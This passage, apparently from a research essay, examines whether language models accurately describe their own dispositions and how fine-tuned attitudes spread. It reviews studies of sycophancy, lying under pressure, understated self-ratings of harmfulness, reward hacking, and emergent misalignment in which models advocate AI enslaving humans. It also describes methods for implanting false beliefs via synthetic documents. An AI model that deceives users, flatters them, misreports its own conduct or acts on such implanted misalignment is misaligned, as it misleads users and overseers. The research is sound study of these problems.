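A model that can't say why it picked a particular answer might still know its general tendencies. Suppose the shop's model says it would tell customers the true battery life, and in tests it nearly always does. Its self-description is accurate, but most AI assistants would probably describe themselves this way and tell the truth about a battery. The model may have learned from its training text that AI assistants are honest, and restated this in the first person. Similarly, a new driver asked how likely she is to have an accident can quote the average for her age group, and she may well be right without knowing anything about her own driving.

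A self-description that comes from a general picture of AI assistants isn't connected to the model's own disposition, so the model might still call itself honest after it had stopped being honest.

### Controls for a generic description

The simplest control is to ask the model the same question about capable AI assistants in general. If that answer predicts the model's behavior as well as its self-description does, the self-description adds no information about how it will behave.

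We can also ask other models to describe themselves and check how well their answers fit the model we are testing. If GPT-5.5's account of itself predicts Claude's behavior as well as Claude's own account does, neither account is very specific to the model that gave it.

Another control is to predict a model's behavior from the average measured behavior of other models, without asking anyone. This shows how much of the behavior is shared. A model with self-knowledge may still predict its own behavior less accurately than this average does, because measured behavior is very informative. Similarly, a person can know herself fairly well and still predict her own habits less accurately than a statistician with data on similar people.

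Finally, anyone we compare with the model should have the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this standard to a narrow question, whether a model can judge the setting that controls how random its output is. It holds that a model with special access to its own state should judge this setting better than another model that sees the same prompt and output.

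### How often a model gives in to pressure

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used most of these controls together. One of their tests concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model answers 20 exam questions in each of 57 subjects. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is correct. For each subject, the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer.

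They then ask the model to predict these rates. When they described the situation to Llama-3.3-70B and asked how often it would change its answer, it predicted 0 percent for every subject. A constant prediction can't show where the model is more likely to give in, so the researchers score its correlation with the measured rates as zero. In the example they present in detail, the model also predicted 0 percent when asked about a capable AI assistant.

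Llama predicted its own behavior better when it saw the exact questions and the user's objection, with a correlation of 0.20. But the average behavior of the other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37. Some subjects apparently make many models give in, perhaps because the models are less sure of their answers there.

A correlation only measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the actual rates. Suppose a model gives in 10, 30 and 50 percent of the time on three subjects and predicts 0, 10 and 20 percent. The correlation is 1, but the predictions are too low by 20 percentage points on average. Blandfort and Pawar therefore report this error separately.

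### Results across nine evaluations

Six of the other eight evaluations cover demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme choices such as blackmail. The remaining two use a simulated airline agent, and measure how often it breaks company policy and how often it hands the customer to a human. The twelve model entries consist of six small or mid-sized models, plus three leading models that each appear twice, with and without reasoning.

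| Information given | Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model's answer about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model's answer about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model's answer about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Another model's answer about it | 0.28 |
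| The exact test items | The model's answer about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model's answer about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| None | Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, so it doesn't show that the generic question is better. The comparison with 0.35 is also slightly unfair to the model, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors.

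A fairer test compares each model's answers with its own behavior and then with other models' behavior. When models had seen the exact items, the first correlation was 0.27 and the second was 0.25. If models were reporting on themselves, we would expect the first to be much larger.

The answers about AI agents in general fit the model that gave them only slightly better than they fit other models, an advantage about as small as that of the answers about the model itself. If models answered the generic question by imagining what they would do, and so drew on self-knowledge, that advantage should have been clear. Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the instructions so that the word "you" didn't appear before the final question. In preliminary tests with this wording, the question about the model itself scored 0.37 and the generic one 0.38.

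There is some evidence of a small self-specific component. After the researchers removed what other models' behavior could predict, answers based on the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behavior. The correlation came mostly from the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. It might reflect self-knowledge, or it might come from careful reading of the items, which the other models' average behavior doesn't capture.

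### How much there was to know

A low correlation means little if the measured rates are too noisy for anyone to predict well. Suppose a model initially answers all 20 questions in a subject correctly, and its true rate of giving in is 30 percent. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 10 percentage points, so even someone who knew the true rate for every subject would not match the measured rates exactly.

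The noise ceiling is the correlation such a perfect predictor would be expected to reach. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it by simulating repeated measurements and taking the square root of their reliability. For example, if two repetitions would correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a correlation of 0.24 is 30 percent of the ceiling. After they excluded cases with a reliability below 0.5, models that saw the exact items typically reached 27 percent of the ceiling, so noise doesn't explain their poor results.

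Self-knowledge also can't show up if all the models behave alike. The researchers estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to one model as:

self-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is about 0.44. The share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. So a model that describes its own accuracy no better than it describes other models' has missed very little.

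The share was 0.76 for demographic bias, which makes that test much more informative. Models that were shown the exact items scored 0.26 on it, whether asked about themselves or about AI agents in general. The share was highest, at about 0.97, for breaking airline policy, where models did slightly better when asked about themselves (0.11 against −0.09). But each of those correlations is based on only seven conditions, and the models were shown only the start of each conversation.

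The leading models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did change its answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves slightly higher rates.

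The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating. Flattering answers can also be more accurate. When models predicted how often they would choose a wrong answer for extra points, their predictions were too low by only 2 percentage points on average, while their answers about AI agents in general were too high by 31.

The honesty evaluation takes statements that a model accepts when asked neutrally, then uses a prompt to pressure the model to contradict them. Models understated how often they would lie by 34 points when given only a description of the evaluation, and overstated it by 15 points when given the exact items. A model's behavior correlated with that of other models at 0.73, which suggests that different models tend to lie in the same circumstances. A model's claim that it wouldn't lie is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under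 pressure, and the behavior of similar models might be better evidence.

### A questionnaire for 25 models

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. Earlier studies had often used personality questionnaires written for people. If the answers didn't predict behavior, those questionnaires might have asked about the wrong traits.

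The answers formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models then wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

If self-descriptions are accurate, models that describe themselves as more cautious should also seem more cautious to people. On average across the five traits, self-descriptions correlated with human ratings at 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded than average. Human ratings correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.51, so raters could detect differences in the replies.

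The models' self-descriptions differed, and the differences were very stable when Contreras repeated the questions, so the models can't all have been describing the same typical assistant. But these differences had little to do with how the models behaved. Perhaps each developer's training gives its models a particular way of talking about themselves, separately from how they treat users.

Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-descriptions and human ratings. Even this is uncertain because there were only 25 models, and the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose didn't clearly write more words (a correlation of 0.12). The trait mainly concerns preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help, so a model might know that it adds these without knowing that its answers are long. Neither kind of self-knowledge would show whether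 the model favors longer answers when it judges other people's writing.

Self-descriptions of responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with users, correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who relied on model judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. The judges' ratings and the self-descriptions may reflect the same notion of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

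Part of this difference could have come from noisier human ratings, since people rated far fewer replies. But when Contreras corrected for noise, the correlation with human ratings rose only to 0.26. The finding comes from one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.04 and no correction for testing several traits, so it doesn't establish that model judges generally share the biases of the models they judge. It is still a good reason to include human raters in such a study.

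### Models that predict their own answers

There is also evidence that a model can learn things about itself that other models can't easily learn about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers. For instance, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji." In a separate conversation, it has to say what the second letter of its answer would be, without writing out any reasoning.

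The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama's answers. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's answers didn't make it as accurate about Llama as Llama was.

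They then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from another model, without telling it about the change. Its self-predictions matched its new answers 35.4 percent of the time and its old ones 21.7 percent. This is closer to what we want from a self-description, because the description changed along with the behavior.

The models probably predict their own behavior by self-simulation, internally working out the answer they would give and then reporting the feature they were asked about. This would explain why they failed on longer outputs. For example, they predicted the length of their own responses no better than always guessing the most common answer would. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reactions correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's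 correctly 76.5 percent of the time.

Critics have argued that similarity explains the advantage, since a model is more similar to itself than to any other model and should predict itself better even without special access to its own states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that found no advantage beyond what similarity explains. It concludes that models predict themselves better because they have access to the concepts they have learned, but that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing.

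Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but neither model predicted its own answers better than the other did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Since those other models came from different families, similarity might account for some of this advantage too.

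### Models that describe tendencies they were trained to have

Betley and colleagues (2025) gave models a new tendency, such as choosing risky gambles, by fine-tuning them on examples that never named it. They then checked whether the models could describe the tendency. A model trained to write insecure code would say that the code it writes is insecure.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on openly available models. With the most extensive training, all the answers about risky gambles correctly described the models' tendency, as did 82 percent of the answers about insecure code. In the third experiment, the models had learned to manipulate a user into saying a particular word, and about 70 percent of their answers fit that word.

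A generic picture of AI assistants can't easily explain this, because typical assistants don't describe their code as insecure. But the models may not have been describing themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues produced almost the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. If that pattern just makes the model more likely to mention risk, the model will answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. To check, we could ask the same model about the habits of a cautious pension manager or another AI assistant. If it calls them risk-seeking too, the training has changed more than its view of itself.

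The patterns for risky gambles and insecure code were also almost unrelated. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may have adopted a separate persona for each context, with no general ability to observe themselves.

A model may also repeat a fact about itself that it learned during fine-tuning. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this possibility about a study in which researchers gave models randomly chosen preferences. The models could report these preferences, and nobody could have guessed them from common sense, since ordinary models' answers were almost uncorrelated with them. But a model could have learned that it cares a lot about price the same way it learns facts about France, without observing how it makes decisions.

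In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions change when their behavior does. They first trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code. The models rated themselves on traits such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

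However, the self-ratings improved more than the behavior did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia answers had an average measured harmfulness of 0.71 and rated themselves at 0.62. After the corrective training, their measured harmfulness was still 0.43, but they rated themselves at only 0.14. Some of this gap may arise because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, while a self-rating may describe typical behavior. Still, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have greatly overestimated how well the corrective training had worked.

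### Why these results differ

The studies asked models to describe quite different things, and some trained the models first.

| Study | What the model had to describe | Training beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Its next answer to one prompt | On facts about its own answers | Beat a different model trained on the same facts |
| Bozoukov and colleagues | A strong new tendency | On examples of the tendency | Usually correct |
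| Vaugrante and colleagues | Its general harmfulness | On wrong answers or insecure code, then on corrections | Followed the changes, but understated what remained |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How its behavior varies across situations | None in the main tests | No better than a generic answer |
| Contreras | Traits on which 25 models differ | None | Close to unrelated, except perhaps for verbosity |

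A model can describe a strong new tendency much more easily than a natural one. A model trained on thousands of insecure programs only has to answer "insecure" rather than "secure." To do well in the sycophancy test, a model has to report that it gives in more often on some subjects than on others, and its training may never have highlighted that difference.

A model's ability to predict a single answer also differs from its knowledge of how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by training four models using Binder and colleagues' method. After training, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting features of its next answer rose from 46 to 74 percent. The correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behavior barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19, and the other three models showed a similar pattern.

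They tentatively suggest that a model can work out its next answer while it processes the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report the result. A single conversation doesn't show how often the model gives in over hundreds of them. Similarly, a person can imagine how she would reply to a particular insult without knowing how often she loses her temper. To learn that, she would need to remember many occasions or have someone tell her.

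Training a model on its own record could supply this information, but Blandfort and Pawar found that such training also changed how the models behaved. A model's self-description can therefore partly describe how it behaved before the training.

None of these studies settles whether models can accurately describe their own position bias, which would be a particularly good test. In the summary comparisons described earlier, Claude-Haiku-4.5 leaned heavily toward the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little or no position bias, so no single description of AI judges can fit both. We could ask each model how often it would choose the second of two equally good summaries, and how often AI judges in general would. If each model's answer about itself roughly matched its measured rate, while both models gave the same answer about judges in general, that would be good evidence of specific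 self-knowledge.

### What a self-description implies for integration

An accurate and specific self-description shows that a disposition is connected to what the model says about itself, especially if the description changes when the disposition does. It doesn't show that the model values anything. If Claude-Haiku-4.5 correctly told us that it favors whichever answer comes second, its position bias would be less isolated than we thought, but the model might have no reason for it and might even call it a fault. People know about many of their own habits, such as biting their nails, without valuing them.

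A false self-description is evidence that a model's disposition isn't connected to how it describes itself, although the disposition may still be connected to its beliefs and judgments. Huck gives a poor account of why he protects Jim, but on Arpaly's reading he still cares about Jim. Training can also prevent a model from describing a tendency it would otherwise report. If a model says it never gives in to pressure but often does, we should trust its behavior over its description, and look at how it judges others who give in.

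A model's flattering errors about itself can be evidence of its evaluations. Models underestimated how often they behaved harmfully and overestimated how often they succeeded, so they seem to recognize which conduct counts as good. Similarly, a man who falsely calls himself generous probably knows that generosity is admirable. His description fits his opinions better than his conduct. He may value generosity and fall short of it, or he may only want to be admired.

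A generic self-description is weak evidence about whether a model's disposition is a genuine value. In a town where everyone is honest, a woman who says "I'm honest, like everyone here" may be relying entirely on what she knows about her neighbors. Her honesty could still be a value that guides what she does, whom she trusts and what she regrets. Values don't have to be unusual, and if developers train many models to be honest, we should expect the models to describe themselves in similar ways. The generic controls show only that we learn nothing about her from her statement beyond what we knew about the town. To find out whether her statement depends on her own honesty, we would have to know whether she would still make it if she became a liar.

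## Changing one attitude to see what else changes

A model's attitudes can agree even if none supports another. To learn whether one attitude supports another, we have to change the first and see whether the second changes too.

Suppose we test 100 models. Of those that favor accurate replies, 82 percent also condemn the salesman who lied about the battery. Of the rest, only 18 percent do. It is tempting to conclude that the models condemn him because they care about accuracy. But perhaps developers trained half of the models on carefully edited text. That training made each of those models 90 percent likely to favor accurate replies and, independently, 90 percent likely to condemn the salesman, while both chances are 10 percent for the other half. These figures produce exactly the correlation we found, although neither attitude affects the other. If we made all 100 models favor accurate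 replies and changed nothing else, only half of them would condemn the salesman:

P(condemns | favors accuracy) = 0.82

P(condemns | do(favors accuracy)) = 0.50

The "do" means that we caused the attitude, whereas in the first line we only observed it. In practice, any training that changes one attitude will also change other things, so we need controls.

### Predictions and controls

A useful intervention has four steps:

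1. Choose one belief or tendency to change, and write down which judgments should follow and which should stay the same.
2. Change it, by training or by prompting, and check that it has changed.
3. Give another copy of the model a control change, using a similar amount and kind of text about something that has no bearing on those judgments.
4. Subtract the effect of the control change from the effect of the first.

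For example, we could teach a model that vacuum cleaner sellers always quote double the tested battery life, and that customers know this and halve the figure. If the model blames the salesman because he deceives people, it should now blame him less for saying 40 minutes. It should still believe that the battery lasts 20 minutes, and still condemn a lie about a drug's side effects. We could teach the control copy instead that the sellers' trade association has moved its head office.

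Suppose blame for the salesman falls from 7 to 3 in the first copy and from 7 to 6 in the control copy. The net effect is (3 − 7) − (6 − 7) = −3. If blame for the drug lie falls by one point in both copies, its net effect is zero, as predicted. But if blame for the drug lie also fell by four points in the first copy, the training would have made the model more tolerant of lying in general.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes an experiment of this kind on factual beliefs. It trained two small Llama 3 models on generated documents that assert a false claim, such as that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. A probe, which is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, then estimated how strongly the model held the claim itself, 20 beliefs that the claim makes more likely, the negations of those beliefs, and 20 unrelated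 beliefs. The estimates run from 0 to 1. For the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, they changed as follows:

| False claim | The claim itself | Beliefs that should rise | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics depends on location | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

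Only the claim about mathematics clearly affected related beliefs. Related beliefs changed more consistently in the smaller model, but so did unrelated ones. If we hadn't also checked unrelated beliefs, we might have concluded that the smaller model's beliefs were better integrated.

The choice of control text also matters in this experiment. Training the larger model on false claims made true and false statements harder to tell apart inside it, reducing the gap between their average scores from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on a set of math problems reduced it to 0.75. Some of the reduction may therefore come from training on an unusual kind of text, whether or not the text is false.

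### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested implanted facts much more thoroughly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible technical falsehoods, or believable news from just before or after the model's training cutoff. For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences.

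They compared three methods of implanting a fact:

- **Prompting:** Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for the model, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing:** an algorithm changed the particular weights that link a subject to an object, so that the best temperature for baking a cake became 450°F and not 350°F.
- **Synthetic documents:** they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

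The first measure was generality, meaning whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. One question asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on baking temperature only because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompted models and document-trained models used the false temperature in such estimates, but directly edited models usually didn't.

The second was robustness. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. In another, Claude argued against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude that it was true. Belief in absurd facts was less robust. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized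 it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. More reasoning made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning at most about 10 percent of the time.

For the third measure, the researchers checked whether the implanted fact resembled genuine knowledge inside the model. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most facts implanted by prompts or documents as true. The researchers then ran a harder test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the last. This probe identified most of the false facts as false. Among the false facts implanted by documents, it missed all the events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated just before.

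| Method | Used in distant inferences | Survived challenges | Resembled genuine knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not | On the ordinary probe only |
| Direct editing | Rarely | No | Mostly not |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, except for absurd facts | On the ordinary probe, and for the most plausible facts on the stricter one |

If a probe can separate implanted facts from genuine ones, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the implanted ones. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and their documents contained an unusually high number of words expressing surprise.

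The variety of the documents matters most for integration. When the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description of a fact, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions about indirect consequences. Repetition apparently taught the model to state the fact without connecting it to much else. Models typically began to accept a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

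Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measure the difference between following a prompt and holding a belief. They count a response as showing belief only if the model uses the fact and doesn't attribute it to the prompt. An ordinary Qwen3-8B showed belief in 9 percent of its answers to simple questions. After training on documents about 10,000 other facts, each paired with a prompt stating the fact, it showed belief in new facts stated in its prompt 86 percent of the time. It still abandoned those facts under pressure more often than models trained on documents about them.

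They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the rate further on some tests. But as Sutradhar and Roger point out, training a model to do well on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. A developer who trained a model to pass tests of integration would have the same problem.

### Adapting the measures to a value

Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs and name normative ones as a gap. Their three measures could be adapted to honesty as follows:

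| Measure | Test for a fact | Test for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | The bakery's maintenance budget | The model designs a bonus scheme for a shop. Does it avoid rewarding staff for misleading customers, though nobody mentioned honesty? |
| Robustness | A debate about baking temperature | Another model argues that small exaggerations are good business. Does the model still advise against them? |
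| Internal representation | Does the false fact look like a true one? | When honesty affects a choice, does the internal state resemble those behind values the model had before? |

The second measure needs the most care, because counting every change of verdict as weakness would reward stubbornness. Someone who values honesty should resist a bad argument for lying, but she should change her mind about the vacuum cleaner salesman if she learns that his customers halve every figure he gives them. Researchers should pair each bad argument with relevant new information and check whether the model changes its verdict only in response to the information.

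A state can change a model's choices and still not meet the third measure. *GYROval* (2026) found that replacing a model's internal activity along certain directions related to cultural values reversed between 50 and 100 percent of its choices. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove the same signals normally govern the model's behavior. In three of the models, the effect was strongest at the first layer, where little processing has happened yet.

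Among recent studies, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, come closest to applying all three measures, although they did so in separate experiments and were not testing for genuine valuing. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, trained copies of four models on one value at a time, and measured how each copy's choices changed with respect to all 66. If a copy acted on some other value at a rate of a before training and a′ afterward, the spread to that value was:

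G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the rate rose

G = (a′ − a)/a if the rate fell

For example, if training on honesty raised the rate of respecting privacy from 0.6 to 0.8, G would be 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap between 0.6 and 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would give −0.5.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how much training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best predictions used the model's internal activity when it applied each value. Their correlation was 0.45, compared with a maximum of about 0.89 for a perfect measure of similarity. This suggests that the effects of training don't spread from one value to another mainly according to what the values mean. But a computer's comparison of two short descriptions is a crude measure of meaning, and a person who thought about how honesty bears on privacy might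 have predicted the effects more accurately.

To test robustness, Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of Qwen3-8B on sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into a conversation, as if the model had written it. Copies whose six values had similar internal representations were more likely to return to those values afterward (a correlation of 0.43). This fits the idea that related values reinforce each other, but it is only a correlation across sets, and some values may just be easier to learn thoroughly.

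Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, also found that inducing one value can change other behaviour in ways the value's meaning can't easily explain. They tried to induce 15 values, one at a time, in eight models. Some side effects were unsurprising, such as more fairness after inducing justice and more transparency after inducing honesty. But inducing any of the 15 values, including honesty, also made models more validating toward users. Honesty gives a model no general reason to validate people, and sometimes gives it a reason not to.

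Much of this may be due to prompting rather than training, because these tests combined fine-tuning with a prompt that told the model to express the value. The Mistral-Instruct model expressed the intended value in 2.8 percent of its texts at first, in 4.5 percent after training alone, and in 42.9 percent with the prompt alone. A useful control would be to train a copy on random examples from the same datasets and prompt it to express something neutral.

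How long a trained value lasts is also unclear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews attempts to instill values with synthetic documents before the later stages of training. In one study the effects survived further reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason. In a third, they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure.

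### Emergent misalignment

The most dramatic spread came from training that wasn't aimed at values. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

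As a control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but presented the code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so writing insecure code can't be enough to cause it. The intention that the examples suggested seems to be what mattered.

A test of integration that measures only how widely a change spreads could give badly wrong results. Changing one narrow habit, writing insecure code, also changed the model's advice, its opinions about AI and, as we saw earlier, its descriptions of itself. The test would rate that habit as one of the best-integrated dispositions ever found in a model, even though no belief about code gives anyone a reason to favor enslaving humans.

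Later studies mostly explain the effect in terms of personas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several features that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behavior.

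*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that misalignment in four unrelated domains depends on a few shared internal directions that exist before any fine-tuning. Keeping these directions out of the model's activity during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to an untouched model produced it. These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation because they show that the directions contribute to the misalignment.

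The directions probably come from stories about bad people. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that strengthening single features in a normal model made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found recurring narratives about villains, domination and harmful agency. In stories, a man who sabotages his employer's software often lies and wants power too. A model that has learned this pattern may adopt the rest of the character after training on one part of it.

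*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes a general theory along these lines, the persona selection model. It holds that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, whose traits then explain most of the model's behavior. But the theory doesn't predict how coherent the character will be or whether its traits explain everything the model does. This limitation matters because most of the answers that Betley and colleagues collected were not misaligned, even on the selected questions.

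Developers also choose characters on purpose. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained three openly available models toward 11 characters, using written principles and generated conversations in which the model reflects on itself. These characters were more robust than those produced by prompts or by adjusting the models' internal activity. The researchers measured the characters by the models' choices, since self-descriptions can be unreliable. Training can therefore produce a fairly lasting character, but this doesn't show whether any of its traits supports another. If training instills kindness and patience together, they will appear together even if the model would be just as patient without the kindness.

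### Rational and associative spread

A change in one attitude can spread rationally, to judgments that depend on that attitude, or associatively, to traits that occur with it in a character the model has learned. Both can make the model's answers look coherent, but they predict different patterns of change.

Consider again the sellers who quote double the tested battery life. We train one copy of a model on documents about this convention, along with messages in which sellers say 40 minutes when the report says 20. We then ask about several cases:

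| Case | If the change spread rationally | If it spread associatively |
|---|---|---|
| A seller says 40 to a customer who knows the convention | Less blame than before | Less blame |
| A seller says 40 to a tourist who has never heard of it | As much blame as before | Less blame |
| A company lies about a drug's side effects | As much blame as before | Less blame |
| The model writes to an annoying customer | As polite as before | Ruder, like a crooked salesman in a film |
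| The model learns that the convention ended last year | Blame for the first seller returns | Blame stays low |

The tourist and the end of the convention are the most informative cases. The tourist case shows whether the model's leniency comes from its belief about the convention or from a general tolerance of false figures. The end of the convention tests whether the leniency still depends on that belief. If the leniency came from a dishonest character, news about the vacuum cleaner trade shouldn't remove it, but unrelated training in decent behavior might. Wang and colleagues used such training to reverse emergent misalignment.

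Emergent misalignment may also result from a rational inference, but that inference would be about which character is speaking. To assess integration, we need to know how the character's own attitudes depend on each other. If someone deliberately writes dangerous code without warning the user, that is evidence that he is malicious, and a malicious person is more likely to give cruel advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* calls this the inference account and contrasts it with a view on which broad misalignment is just a by-product of how training adjusts the model. On the inference account, the model is like a novelist who decides that a character is a swindler and reasonably infers that he also cheats at cards. The swindler doesn't cheat at cards because of anything he believes about swindling.

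*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to block the spread by changing a belief. It trained a model on about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people regard reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as helpful for making AI safe. If broad misalignment arises because the model takes reward hacking as a sign of bad intentions, this belief should have prevented it, but it did not. The belief may have been too shallow, as the title suggests, or the spread may not depend on such beliefs. The security-course control did work, perhaps because the training examples themselves included the innocent explanation, so the model didn't have to recall it from elsewhere.

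Slocum and colleagues similarly found that models can fail to use what they could easily infer. They began every training document with a notice saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in absurd claims but had little effect on belief in plausible ones. The models recognized the documents as false when asked, yet still learned from them. So a model may acquire a belief without regard to the evidence and then use it sensibly in further reasoning.

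When several traits occur together in examples, a model may also learn the wrong one. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) showed models choices in which a deeper value coincided with a shallow preference, such as one about style, and then separated the two. The models mostly followed the shallow preference. They did much better when told which value the choices expressed, so they could apply the values but had trouble inferring them. This suggests that training a model on honest answers written in a formal style may increase its formality more than its honesty. It doesn't show what the models themselves value, because the task was to predict someone else's choices.

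An attitude that began as an association can later come to be held for reasons. A teenager may adopt her friends' politics along with their taste in music, then read about the issues and come to hold her opinions for reasons. To find out whether this has happened, we would see whether she changes her opinions when she learns that one of her reasons was false, rather than ask where they came from.

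### Whether the value belongs to a persona

Even a cluster that passes these tests might belong only to a persona, like the scrupulous judge described earlier.

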